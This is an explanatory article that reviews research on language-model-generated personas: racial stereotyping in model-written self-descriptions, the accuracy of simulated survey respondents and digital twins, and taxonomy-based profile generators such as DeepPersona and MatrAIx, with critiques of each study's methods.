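The models often used what the researchers call racially and culturally coded language. Distinctive words for Black profiles included "Atlanta," "justice" and "jazz," while those for Hispanic profiles included "abuela" (grandmother), "salsa" and "arroz" (rice). Asian profiles featured "immigrant" and "kimchi," Native American profiles "ancestor" and "elders," and White profiles "hiking," "town" and "husband." People of every race writing about themselves mostly used everyday words such as "work," "people," "time" and "family."

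An earlier version of the paper (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the difference. One participant was a Black woman in her early fifties who managed engineering projects and had never married. She wrote about raising five children alone, volunteering as a patient advocate and living with a damaged immune system. The printed passage doesn't mention her race. Given only her race, GPT-4o wrote about gospel music, natural hair care and teaching Black history. Given her full profile, it made her an engineer, but one whose defining trait was resilience, acquired as "the only woman and person of color in the room."

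GPT-4o had no information about the children or the illness. But it could have written about bridges, budgets or difficult clients, and instead it used her occupation to write more about her race. Adding attributes to a profile may therefore change the setting of a stereotyped story but leave the stereotype in place.

The models' answers were also more positive than people's. On a scale from −1 to 1, one sentiment classifier gave an average of 0.81 to the models' answers for Hispanic profiles and 0.48 to answers by Hispanic participants. The researchers call this "benevolent bias" and say it is most pronounced for minorities. That is true of Hispanic and Black profiles, but by the same classifier the gap was smaller for Asian profiles (0.08) than for White ones (0.18). Since the models' answers were more positive for all four groups, much of the difference comes from how these models write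 in general.

### Variety by race, with people for comparison

Unlike Lee and colleagues, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could compare the variety among the generated profiles for each racial group with the variety among its real members. The table shows their scores when the models were given only race. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much less varied the generated profiles were than what people wrote about themselves.

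| Group | Models | People | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.684 | 1.917 | 12% |
| Black | 1.388 | 1.878 | 26% |
| Hispanic | 1.190 | 1.974 | 40% |
| Asian | 1.110 | 1.857 | 40% |
| Native American | 1.101 | 1.905 | 42% |

The human scores are nearly equal, and White participants don't have the highest. The models' scores drop sharply for minorities. This suggests that the similar pattern in ChatGPT's short texts didn't reflect a real difference between groups.

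The paper defines its variety scores as the mean pairwise cosine distance, which can't exceed about 1.05 for groups of this size, so the printed values must be on another scale, perhaps doubled. Doubling wouldn't affect the percentages. The paper's "novelty" score, which is higher for minorities, adds no separate evidence of stereotyping. The paper presents it as evidence that models make racial groups too different from each other, but defines it as the gap between the variety within a group and the variety in all the texts, so a group with unusually uniform texts automatically gets a high score. The five groups rank in exactly the opposite order on novelty and variety.

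Across all groups, adding details to the prompt raised the variety score from 1.621 with race alone to 1.713 with the full profile, compared with 1.910 for people. This closed about a third of the gap. The extra attributes came from real participants, so they occurred in realistic combinations, unlike those in most generated profiles.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues describe the low variety among minority profiles as a form of erasure. Every prompt named a race, so this is sameness within groups rather than erasure in Dhingra's sense.

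### Generic wording

Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025), in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, looked for stereotyping in how abstract model-written texts are. Psychologists have found that people describe behavior they expect from a group in abstract terms ("he is punctual") and surprising behavior in concrete ones ("he arrived at 9:20"). If models do the same, their texts should be more abstract when the person described fits a stereotype.

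The researchers asked six open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, to write short texts about people such as a German who is always on time. In other versions, the German was not always on time or had a random trait, such as hating mice. Each model wrote first as an ordinary assistant and then in 11 political or generational roles, such as a socialist, a conservative or a baby boomer.

Neither the trait nor the role had much effect on how abstract the descriptions were. On a scale from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete), the largest Qwen model, writing as an assistant, scored 2.99 for stereotypical traits, 2.93 for their opposites and 2.96 for random traits. The roles did change the wording. But a model playing a millennial described millennials about as abstractly as one playing a baby boomer did, although people usually describe their own group less abstractly.

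Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that the texts are generic and stereotyped whatever role the model plays. The evidence that the texts are generic is good, but the evidence of stereotyping is weaker because the models didn't show the pattern that was supposed to reveal it. The researchers instead treat the abstract language in all the texts as a sign of stereotyping, but a model might describe everyone vaguely without relying on stereotypes.

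The human texts are Reddit users' replies to the question "What stereotype is 100% accurate about you?", so people are describing themselves, but they were asked for stereotypes. The replies scored 3.35 for concreteness, higher than the models' texts, so abstract wording can't be a reliable sign of stereotyping here. They are also hard to compare with the models' texts because they are much shorter, averaging only 27 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with more than 100 in texts by the largest models.

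The researchers themselves read 720 texts by the two largest models, which provides more direct evidence. They found recurring themes, including resilience to hardship in texts about marginalized groups. Cheng and colleagues had found the same theme in older models from a different company.

### When mentioning a group isn't stereotyping

Real people also talk about their race, gender and disabilities. When a prompt says "You are a 52-year-old Black woman," a model that mentions being Black is following the instructions, so counting such mentions can't show that the model is stereotyping. The five studies handle this problem differently.

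| Study | Did researchers name the group to the people? | Safeguard against counting mere mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Only when people imagined being of another race | Names every group to the model, including White men; one test removes identity words |
| Lee and colleagues | No people took part | Names every group to the model; compares texts within topics |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, in the question about life in America | Removes identity words from all answers |
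| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | No | Names every race to the model; adds other attributes |
| Sommerauer and colleagues | No, people chose which group to mention | Measures abstraction instead of mentions |

The prompts name every group, including White people, which controls for the effect of naming a race. White profiles still dwell on race less than others do, so the instruction alone doesn't explain the emphasis. Told to describe a White man, GPT-4 wrote about pale skin that reddens when he forgets his sunscreen, while its Asian woman had eyes that held "the stories and secrets of my ancestry."

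A Black American might have more reason than a White American to bring up race, so an unequal rate of mention in model-written profiles could be accurate. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues have the human texts to check this, but they mentioned race in every prompt to a model and never in their questions to people. This mismatch must explain part of the difference in racial language between the two sets of texts. The full-profile prompts reduce the mismatch but don't remove it, because race is still one of the six facts they give. The models' racial language persisted with these prompts.

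Wang and colleagues used a stronger safeguard by removing the identity words from the answers. This deletes "as a woman" but keeps whatever the speaker says next. The models' answers still differed more between identities than people's answers did, even when those people were outsiders imitating a group. This is the best evidence in these studies that models exaggerate differences between groups rather than just naming the groups. The researchers admit that the removal was imperfect, and some words closely tied to an identity surely remained.

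Cheng and colleagues tried something similar with a classifier, a program that guesses which group a text describes. After they removed pronouns and explicit references to race and gender, it was 96% accurate on GPT-4's texts. If that figure averages separate yes-or-no guesses for each of the 15 combinations of race and gender, it is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "no" would be right 93% of the time. They don't report the classifier's accuracy on human self-descriptions, which might also reveal a good deal about the writer.

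Self-descriptions sometimes match familiar associations. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, the distinctive words of Asian participants include "math," "anime" and "games," and those of Native American participants include "native." With only 26 Asian and 22 Native American participants, a few people who used these words often could account for the result. Still, these examples show why a word that fits a stereotype isn't automatically an error in a generated profile. Judging it requires comparing how often it appears in generated profiles with how often real group members use it, and checking whether it displaces everything else.

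A better experiment would ask some people to describe themselves and others to describe themselves as, say, a Black woman or a White man, then give models the same two prompts. If people given the second prompt also began to write about heritage and resilience, the question would explain some of the apparent stereotyping. If they still wrote about their children and their work, the stereotyping would come from the models.

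## Simulated survey respondents compared with real ones

Surveys allow a fairer comparison than self-descriptions because a researcher can ask a person and a model playing a profile the same question in the same words. Pollsters have also asked real people thousands of survey questions and published the answers broken down by age, race, party and other characteristics.

*Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers on how well language models represent demographic groups and found that only 29% reached positive conclusions. The results conflict partly because a simulated survey can get the overall answer about right while misrepresenting most of the groups within it.

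### How a profile answers a survey

To simulate a respondent, a researcher prompts a model with a profile and a multiple-choice question, and tells it to answer as that person. The prompt might describe Ruth Delaney, the dispatcher from Dayton, and ask whether she has a great deal of confidence in banks, only some, or hardly any. The researcher repeats this for every profile and compares the share of each answer with its share in a real survey.

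*Speak vs. Know* (2026) describes two other ways to get a distribution of answers, which are to read off the probability that the model gives each option or to ask the model to state the probabilities. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models on ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Stated probabilities were closer to people's answers, with an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.01 to 0.02, compared with 0.06 to 0.09 when the models gave single answers. This fits the finding by Jang and colleagues that models describe distributions better than they sample from them.

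Many of these comparisons use OpinionQA, a set of questions and answers from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) assembled it for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They chose polls because experts select the topics and word the questions to be unambiguous, the answers come with each respondent's demographic group, and multiple-choice questions are easy to put in a prompt.

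### More written detail, more Democratic votes

*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, a position paper by Li, Chen and colleagues, reports the largest test of whether the way people make profiles affects survey results. The researchers began with 1,000 census-based records for each US state and had six open models expand them in three ways. That produced roughly a million profiles of four types:

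| Type of profile | What the language model contributes |
|---|---|
| Census record | Nothing; age, sex, race and state come from census data on how these attributes combine |
| Objective table | Chooses values such as education, income and occupation from fixed lists |
| Subjective table | Also writes attributes without fixed lists, such as political affiliation and leisure preferences |
| Free description | Writes a detailed description of the person, starting from the census record |

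The researchers then had models vote as these people in the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. The census records gave the results closest to the real ones. The more the model had written, the further left the results moved. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the free descriptions and cast the votes, every state voted Democratic in the simulated 2024 election, although Donald Trump won 31 states in the real one. The results also moved left for 2016 and 2020, even though the models' training data presumably included the real results.

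Li and colleagues measured accuracy with an alignment score, one minus the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real results. With two candidates, a simulation that gives one candidate 60% of the vote instead of the real 50% scores 0.9. They also had the models answer for profiles written by other models, and found the same kind of bias across these combinations.

The paper goes too far in calling this left-leaning bias universal, because its appendix describes another model, Yi-34B, that leaned strongly to the right in a simulation of the 2020 election. The direction of the error therefore depends on the model, and a researcher can't correct for it by shifting every result to the right.

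The effect also appeared outside voting. On 20 questions about consumer choices, education, entertainment, climate and technology, simulated respondents whose profiles had more model-written detail more often preferred an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, the humanities to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. There were no human answers to these questions, so the results show that the type of profile changes the answers but not which type gives the right ones.

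To compare simulated respondents with real ones, Li and colleagues used the first 500 questions in OpinionQA, which cover 15 topics. They calculated an alignment score for each of the four types of profile and ranked the topics by how much the scores differed among the types. On topics where the scores differ widely, a simulated survey's results depend heavily on how the profiles were written.

Li and colleagues also looked for a cause in the profiles. The more of a profile the model had written, the more positive and subjective an automatic sentiment tool rated it. In the free descriptions of people in Florida, common words included "love," "proud," "family" and "community," while words about hardship were absent. The researchers suggest that these cheerful, emotional profiles skew the answers, particularly on social issues.

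This explanation is possible but untested. It assumes that the answering model associates a positive tone with left-leaning views, though many cheerful people who love their families vote Republican. Rewriting the same profiles in a neutral tone and repeating the election would test it. A simpler explanation is that the models directly assigned left-leaning politics to too many people. The subjective tables include political affiliation, so counting the Democrats in each state's published profiles would check this.

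### Digital twins of real people

Using the records of real people removes the risk of invented details. In 2026, Pew made "digital twins" of members of its survey panel. According to *Necessary for What?*, Pew gave a language model each person's demographic profile and earlier answers, and asked it to complete new questionnaires as that person.

Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, conclude that the twins estimated public opinion poorly. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), a chapter of the same report, they add that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

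These errors can't come from demographic skew or stereotypes in the profiles, because each twin had a real panelist's details. They come from how the model used those details, or from the lack of other information needed to predict the answers. Pew's result therefore suggests that better profiles alone won't produce accurate surveys.

*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* found a different error, in which a simulation called THESEUS pulled every party group toward an even split. The study is by Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome. THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Its overall error was 6.6 points, but because of the pull toward an even split, the error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4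 for independents.

Errors for each party can almost cancel out in the overall result. If 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support a policy, and a model reports 76% and 24%, it is off by 14 points for each party but exactly right for a population with equal numbers of both.

Simulating more people also did little to reduce the error, which fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points when the sample grew from 500 to 5,000. With real respondents chosen at random, a sample ten times as large would cut the sampling error by about two thirds. Applying the same calculation to simulated respondents gives a tiny margin of error that doesn't account for the model's bias.

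Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* also compared synthetic survey data with the outcomes of 14 races. The synthetic data had a root mean square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. The difference is modest and the number of races is small, but elections are a useful test because their results can't have been in the model's training data.

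### Less accurate than the survey average

A model's answers for a demographic group can look reasonably accurate without containing any information about that group. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested for this with three leading models and ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. The models answered for groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment.

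Giving every group the survey's average answer would have been more accurate than using the simulated answers. This can happen easily. Suppose four equally large groups support a policy at rates of 44%, 48%, 52% and 56%. Guessing 50% for each gives an average error of 4 points. A model that gets the differences between the groups exactly right but puts every figure 6 points too high has an average error of 6 points.

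So a model may do worse than guessing the average without getting the group differences wrong. Ratto has more direct evidence of errors in those differences, since the models rarely matched real respondents on which groups differed most. They made groups too similar on some topics and too different on others. For example, they erased differences in reported access to services and exaggerated some differences by education, sex and race. Models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so no single correction would work for all of them.

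Across all questions, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Some of the extra error for small minorities could come from the surveys, because percentages based on few respondents are less precise. Small samples are less likely to explain the extra error for people with less education or lower incomes, because most surveys include many of them.

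The survey average is a demanding standard in one respect, because nobody knows it until real people have answered the question. But comparing a simulation with that average shows how much information about groups the simulation adds. *Population Fidelity* (2026) makes a similar comparison and finds that much of the models' apparent accuracy comes from being near the center of the survey. One component of its overall score measures whether a model recovers the pattern of differences between groups. That component was the weakest in 159 of the combinations tested, while accuracy was never the weakest.

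Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to individuals. They built a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. It correctly predicted 58.9% of individual answers to the General Social Survey, and the best model only matched it. On questions from the World Values Survey, which spans 63 countries in the wave they used, the table was right 38.8% of the time, while the models were right 17% to 25% of the time when they gave single answers. This table also needs earlier human answers to the same question, but using it costs almost nothing once they exist.

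### Understated and exaggerated differences

Studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other about whether models make groups too similar or too different.

In one comparison, simulated respondents varied too little. According to Pipeline Mag's *Synthetic Users Match the Headline and Get the Segments Wrong* (2026), an AI-written trade article, the design consultancy Nielsen Norman Group asked 604 real professionals and 120 simulated ones an open-ended question about professional terminology. Terms containing "UX" (user experience) were the most common in both groups, but the real people used more than 50 different labels, while the simulated ones used about a dozen.

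Among product managers, 93% of the simulated respondents used UX terms, compared with 44% of the real ones. The consultancy warns that synthetic data may understate differences between groups, but here the simulation seems to have reversed one. Real product managers were less likely to use UX terms than real professionals overall (about 70%), while simulated product managers were more likely to use them than simulated professionals overall (84%).

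*Necessary for What?* provides stronger evidence that models understate differences between groups. It compared answers from eleven open models with two surveys of Americans, using pairs of groups whose survey answers clearly differed by at least 5 points. In the median model, these differences were about a fifth as large as in the surveys. Black survey respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to think the federal government should give no priority to reducing economic inequality, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other.

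Chen and colleagues found the opposite. They measured how much of the variation in answers a group explains, using a statistic called eta-squared:

η² = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

The share of variation explained by group is 0 if the groups have the same average answer and 1 if everyone in a group answers alike but the groups differ. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, compared with 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% and up to 67%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, the median gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real one on the American questions and 2.5 times on the international ones.

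The typical size of this exaggeration is uncertain because the human figures come from the full surveys, while the models' figures come from only about 100 respondents per question. η², like Cramér's V, tends to be too high in small samples. With 100 people in seven political categories, chance alone gives an average η² of about 0.06. The median excess on the American questions was between 0.03 and 0.10, depending on the model and prompt, so chance could account for much of it. Small samples also widen the gap between the highest and lowest groups.

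Chance can't explain the extreme cases, though. Real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government should do more to provide for everyone, while the model's simulated respondents differed by 74.

### How both can be true

The variance between groups and the variance within them are separate quantities, and a model can get either one wrong. Here is a made-up question with a scale from 1 to 10, answered by equal numbers of liberals and conservatives:

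| | Liberal average | Conservative average | Gap | Standard deviation within each group | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.04 |
| Model A | 5.2 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Model B | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.26 |

Model A understates the gap between the groups, but its simulated respondents within each group give nearly the same answer. As a result, politics explains nine times as much of the variation in its answers as it does among real people. One researcher could accurately report that Model A makes the groups too similar, and another that it overstates how strongly politics predicts answers. Model B preserves the variation within each group but exaggerates the gap between groups.

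A loss of variation within groups can also widen or narrow the gap between them. Suppose each simulated respondent gives the most common answer in their group. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, all the simulated Democrats will support it and all the simulated Republicans will oppose it, so a gap of 20 points becomes 100. If the real figures are 80% and 60%, all the simulated respondents will support it and the gap will disappear. This would produce both of Pew's findings, with exaggerated group differences when the most common answers differ and nearly universal answers when they match.

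But some errors happen only when the model is wrong about the group. In one of the surveys in *Necessary for What?*, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that ensuring retirees have enough to live on isn't the federal government's job. Seven of the eleven models had atheists saying this more often. Giving everyone their group's most common answer can't reverse a difference on a two-option question, so these models must have been wrong about what Catholics or atheists think.

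The studies also use different questions. *Necessary for What?* counts only differences that exist among real people, but Chen and colleagues included questions on which real groups barely differ. On those questions, almost any error looks like exaggeration.

The topic also affects the error, but its direction is hard to predict. On one of the surveys in *Necessary for What?*, the median model reproduced 76% of the differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of the differences in their attitudes. Chen and colleagues, however, found their largest exaggerations in attitudes. Anyone relying on a difference between simulated groups should first check it against a sample of real people.

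### Errors in the profile and errors in the model that plays it

A wrong survey result can come from profiles that misrepresent the population, or from a model that plays accurate profiles badly. The two errors can also cancel out. Suppose a population is half Democrats and half Republicans, and 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a policy, for a total of 55%. If 70% of the profiles are Democrats, and 70% of the simulated Democrats and 20% of the simulated Republicans support the policy, the total is again 55%, although both the profiles and the model are wrong. This ambiguity affects any test that uses survey answers to evaluate profiles, including the tests in DeepPersona.

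To separate errors caused by generated profiles from other errors, a researcher needs real people whose attributes and answers are both known. If a model answers incorrectly when given a person's true profile, the error comes from the model or from what the profile omits. If the answers get worse when only the profile changes, from the true one to a generated one, the generated profile caused the decline. Repeating the test with several models shows whether the result depends on the model.

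Li and colleagues' design partly addresses this, because when the answering model stays the same and only the type of profile changes, any change in the result must come from the profile text. But this doesn't show that the text misrepresents the population. A census record contains only four facts, including the person's state, which is a strong predictor of how people vote. In a long description, the model may give the state less weight and default to its own political leanings. If so, even an accurate description could move the result to the left. Swapping profiles between models doesn't rule this out, because most of the models lean the same way.

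The design in *Necessary for What?* separates the two better. For each of about 2,500 real people in the two surveys, the models received eight of that person's earlier answers and had to predict others. The researchers kept those eight answers fixed and changed only the demographic profile, using either the person's own or that of a randomly chosen respondent. For one of the surveys, they also tried profiles from census records and from NVIDIA's Nemotron collection.

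Even when given people's own profiles, the language models missed 55% of the real differences between groups. A simple statistical model with the same information missed 19%, so the profiles contained useful information that the language models failed to use. The comparison favors the statistical model because it had learned from other people's answers to the same questions. The language models had not seen such answers, which would also be unavailable to a model simulating a new survey.

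The swapped profiles showed that differences between income groups in the models' answers followed the income stated in the prompt. In the real survey, people with household incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to hold stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside retirement accounts. When the researchers assigned profiles at random, the median model gave a difference of 51 points when they grouped the answers by the income in the prompt, and 2 points when they grouped them by people's actual incomes.

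The model therefore answered from the label and barely used what the person's other answers revealed about their wealth. A common check on simulated surveys is whether they reproduce known differences between groups. A model can pass this check just by having learned what people associate with each label, so passing doesn't show that it can represent someone who is unusual for their group.

In each of five model families, the larger of two versions reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the differences in one of the surveys than the smaller one. The best models, including recent commercial ones such as GPT-6.1 Terra, still reproduced about 60%, compared with 82% for the statistical model. But in Chen and colleagues' study, larger models exaggerated group differences at least as much as smaller ones in most comparisons.

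Some errors have nothing to do with who the person is, so better profiles would not fix them. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options on the American questions, about 10% of the answers from two Claude models changed, compared with 1% to 3% when they ran the same prompt twice.

With four attributes, the Nemotron profiles brought the models' estimates for the whole population about as close to the real figures as people's own records did. With nine, including exact age, occupation and city, the estimates were worse than with no profile. More model-written detail also led to worse results for the elections. However, the researchers attached each Nemotron profile to an unrelated person's survey answers. A detailed profile is more likely than a brief one to conflict with those answers, so the experiment can't show how well the same profiles would do by themselves.

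## How taxonomy-based sampling builds a profile

In taxonomy-based sampling, a fixed procedure makes some of the decisions about a fictional person that a language model would otherwise make. The procedure uses an attribute taxonomy, a tree or list of the attributes that can describe someone, from broad categories such as health to specific traits such as sleep habits. *DeepPersona* and *MatrAIx* both work this way, but ordinary software sets only a handful of values in *DeepPersona* and every value of a sampled profile in *MatrAIx*. *Tag-First* (Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) describes a smaller tool for bias tests that also fixes a person's attributes before a model writes any text.

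### Selecting attributes and assigning values

When someone uses a free prompt, the model decides both which facts to mention and what those facts are. *DeepPersona* treats these as two separate probabilities. Let S be the facts known at the start, T the taxonomy and k the number of attributes wanted. The probability of a whole profile P is then a product over the k attributes:

Pr(P | S, k) = ∏ Pr(aᵢ | S, P₍<ᵢ₎, T) × Pr(vᵢ | aᵢ, S, P₍<ᵢ₎)

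Here aᵢ is an attribute, such as family history, vᵢ is its value, such as "grandparents came from Poland," and P₍<ᵢ₎ is the profile so far. The first factor is attribute selection and the second is value assignment. The taxonomy appears only in the first factor, so it doesn't directly influence the values.

A made-up example shows what controlling selection can achieve. Suppose that without this control, a model mentions family history in 50% of its profiles of Asian women and 10% of its profiles of White men. Of the profiles that mention family history, 90% of the women's and 20% of the men's discuss migration.

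| Who selects "family history" | Women's profiles with migration | Men's profiles with migration | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 45% | 2% | 43 points |
| Software, for 30% of all profiles | 27% | 6% | 21 points |
| Software, for every profile | 90% | 20% | 70 points |

In the second row, selecting the attribute equally often for both groups halves the gap, but the model still writes about migration for 90% of the women whose family history it describes. The procedure in the third row also treats both groups alike, but its profiles are more stereotyped than those from the free prompt. A long profile has more values for the model to fill in, and it can fill each one with a stereotype.

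Controlling values means that software decides, for example, whether a person's family migrated, using a probability that someone has specified. The result is only as good as that probability, but anyone can look the probability up.

*DeepPersona* also argues that simply asking a model for more and more attributes "provably saturates in diversity" and drifts toward stereotypes. The paper cites OpenCharacter for this but gives no proof. The claim is plausible, but it supports changing how attribute values are chosen at least as much as changing how attributes are selected.

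### Growing a tree from conversations

DeepPersona looked for attributes in dialogues between users and chatbots rather than listing them by hand. It used GPT-4.1-mini to judge, for each question, whether knowing more about the user would allow a better answer. A request for a fitness plan would pass this test, while a question about the boiling point of water would not. Filtering out the questions that failed left 62,224 question-answer pairs.

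The same model then extracted attributes from each pair and arranged them in paths, such as Lifestyle → Food Preference → Vegan. The researchers had written the 12 broad categories that begin the paths, including health, relationships, education, core values and media consumption. They limited the paths to about three levels because longer ones ended in trivia, such as a particular model of shoe.

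To clean the tree, the procedure filters it, merges similar nodes, and filters it again. In each filtering round, a model checks each path from its tip toward the root. If a node is too specific, the model tries to rewrite it. If that fails, the procedure deletes the node and checks its parent. In the merging step, the model combines nodes it rates as more than 70% similar. The final tree has 8,496 distinct nodes.

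Some nodes in the tree may be values rather than attributes, which gives the tree some control over a profile's values. For example, "vegan" is a value of the attribute "food preference," so selecting it as a node already decides what the person eats. Under the filtering instructions, the model should reject specific instances such as "Python" or "Manager," so the finished tree should contain few such nodes.

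### From anchors to life stories

The procedure first fixes each profile's anchor attributes and uses them as context for everything else. In DeepPersona, these are age, location, career, personal values, life attitude, a personal story, and hobbies and interests. The starting record also includes gender. A user can supply some of the anchor attributes, for example by asking for a 35-year-old nurse, or can start from a short biography.

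Software draws age, gender, occupation and location from tables because a model left to choose them tends to default to a majority culture. The tables can have biases too, although *DeepPersona* calls this step "bias-free value assignment." For example, a table that lists every country once would make the set geographically broad but include far too many people from small countries such as Iceland. The paper says the sources of its tables are in the appendix, but they aren't there. It also doesn't explain whether the software draws the four values together or separately, and separate draws could produce implausible combinations such as a 19-year-old judge.

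Next, the software picks "positive," "negative" or "neutral" at random, with equal odds. It puts this word into a prompt along with the person's age, gender, occupation, city and country, and the model writes a short phrase describing the person's core values. From the same facts and the new phrase, the model then writes a life attitude and a way of coping with problems. It then invents one to three stories from the person's life, each 150 to 200 words long. Finally, it infers two hobbies from a story.

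For the fictional Ruth Delaney, the tables would supply her age (61), gender (female), job (dispatcher), and location (Dayton, Ohio). If the software picked "negative," the model might write that she believes in relying on nobody. It might then give her a weary outlook and a story about a factory closing the week after her husband bought a truck. Based on that story, it might add that she repairs old radios alone in the evenings.

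Stereotypes can return at this point because the model infers values from demographic facts. Nothing in the procedure prevents it from giving a mechanic in Beirut a belief in family honor and a mechanic in Copenhagen a belief in personal freedom. The instructions for the stories may make this worse, since they call for events "closely related to their country and region." This could produce accurate local detail, but it could also lead the model to include a drought in every Kenyan's story.

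The random choice of tone is a sensible safeguard against the cheerfulness that Li and colleagues found in model-written profiles. But the model still decides what a negative outlook consists of, so it could follow gender stereotypes by making pessimistic women anxious and pessimistic men bitter. The equal odds are also arbitrary, since they would give about a third of the population a negative value system and the paper cites no survey to support that share.

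The prompts also contain cruder safeguards, telling the model to avoid the word "balance" and anything related to community, presumably because it overused both. Banning an overused answer doesn't make the other answers more realistic, and it makes the profiles less accurate for the many people who do care most about their community.

The prompt for hobbies contains only the story, which prevents the model from stereotyping someone's hobbies by gender or country only if the story doesn't reveal them. Most 150-word stories reveal the main character's gender, and the instructions ask for a connection to the country. A better way to measure how much the demographic facts matter would be to change only "female" to "male" in the prompt for core values, repeat this for a few thousand people, and compare the results.

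### Near, middle and far attributes

Once the core attributes are set, DeepPersona selects the rest. It converts each candidate attribute into an embedding and measures its cosine similarity to the core attributes. It then sorts the candidates by similarity, divides them into a near, a middle and a far third, and samples from these in the ratio 5:3:2. A profile with 200 sampled attributes would have 100 near, 60 middle and 40 far ones. The near attributes should keep the person coherent, while the far ones should add surprising details. For a nurse, shift patterns might be a near attribute and taste in video games a far one.

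This sampling favors near attributes, although the paper calls it "balanced." Choosing 200 attributes uniformly at random would give about 67 from each third. Under the paper's method, if all 8,496 nodes are candidates, a given near attribute has a 3.5% chance of appearing in a profile and a given far one has a 1.4% chance. Still, profiles written from a free prompt might never include most of the far attributes.

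This step can introduce stereotypes if the software compares candidate attributes with the person's own values, such as "nurse" or "Lagos." The three groups would then differ from person to person. Attributes to do with migration or religion might be nearer to Lagos than to Leeds, which would bring back the uneven selection that a taxonomy is supposed to prevent. If the software instead compares candidates with the names of the core attributes, such as "occupation," the groups are the same for everyone, and a person's background can't affect which attributes they get. The paper refers to similarity with "pre-defined core attributes," which suggests that the software compares candidates with the names, although using the person's values would do more to keep each profile coherent.

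A far attribute can also have an unsurprising value. The software can select "taste in video games" for a 70-year-old nurse, but the model may fill it with "doesn't play." This matters because Sun and colleagues' evidence that unexpected facts reduce stereotyping is about values. Knowing only that a profile will cover someone's hobbies wouldn't have had that effect.

### Progressive filling

*DeepPersona* also describes selection as a random walk through the tree. The software repeatedly picks an unexplored branch at random, favoring rarer ones, and works through the broad levels before the specific ones until it has enough attributes. The paper doesn't explain how this walk fits with the 5:3:2 rule, which instead favors attributes close to the anchors.

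The model fills in the selected attributes step by step, with each prompt including the profile so far. It starts with demographic details, followed by career, values, life and hobbies, then everything else. Finally, it writes a prose summary.

This order keeps the facts consistent. If attribute 40 makes Ruth a vegetarian, the model has that fact available when it writes about her favorite restaurant in attribute 140. But an early stereotype can spread the same way. If one of the first attributes describes her as lonely because she is divorced, the model may later give her a quiet apartment, a cat, a television habit and a distrust of neighbors, each consistent with what came before.

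The tables set only four of about 200 values. DeepPersona therefore controls which attributes a profile covers much more than it controls their values. It should be good at making a model write about subjects it would otherwise skip, but it has few ways to change what the model writes about them.

### Drawing values along a dependency graph

*MatrAIx* samples every value in a profile instead of having a language model choose any of them. It describes people with 1,290 attributes, each with a fixed list of possible values. Age is divided into brackets, for example, and risk tolerance ranges from "risk-averse" to "risk-seeking." Every sampled profile has a value for every attribute, so there is no step for selecting attributes.

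To keep the values realistic in combination, the researchers built a dependency graph. An arrow runs from one attribute to another if the second depends on the first, so age has an arrow to education, and main language and region both have arrows to English proficiency. The graph contains no loops, which allows the software to draw the "parents" of an attribute before the attribute itself. The probability of each value v is then

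Pr(v | parents) ∝ π(v) × r(v) × m(v)

The prior, π, is the share of the whole population with that value. The adjustment, r, raises or lowers that share to fit the parents' values. The mask, m, is 0 for combinations the rules forbid and 1 for all others. The symbol ∝ means that the software rescales the products to sum to one.

Here is an invented case, in which the software has already drawn English as a person's main language and now needs their English proficiency:

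| Proficiency | Prior | Adjustment | Mask | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Fluent | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Basic | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| None | 0.3 | Any | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 1.15, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The mask removes "none" because anyone whose main language is English knows at least some English. The adjustment makes "basic" less likely but still possible. Keeping the two steps separate means that rare combinations can still be sampled, with low probability, and only impossible ones get zero.

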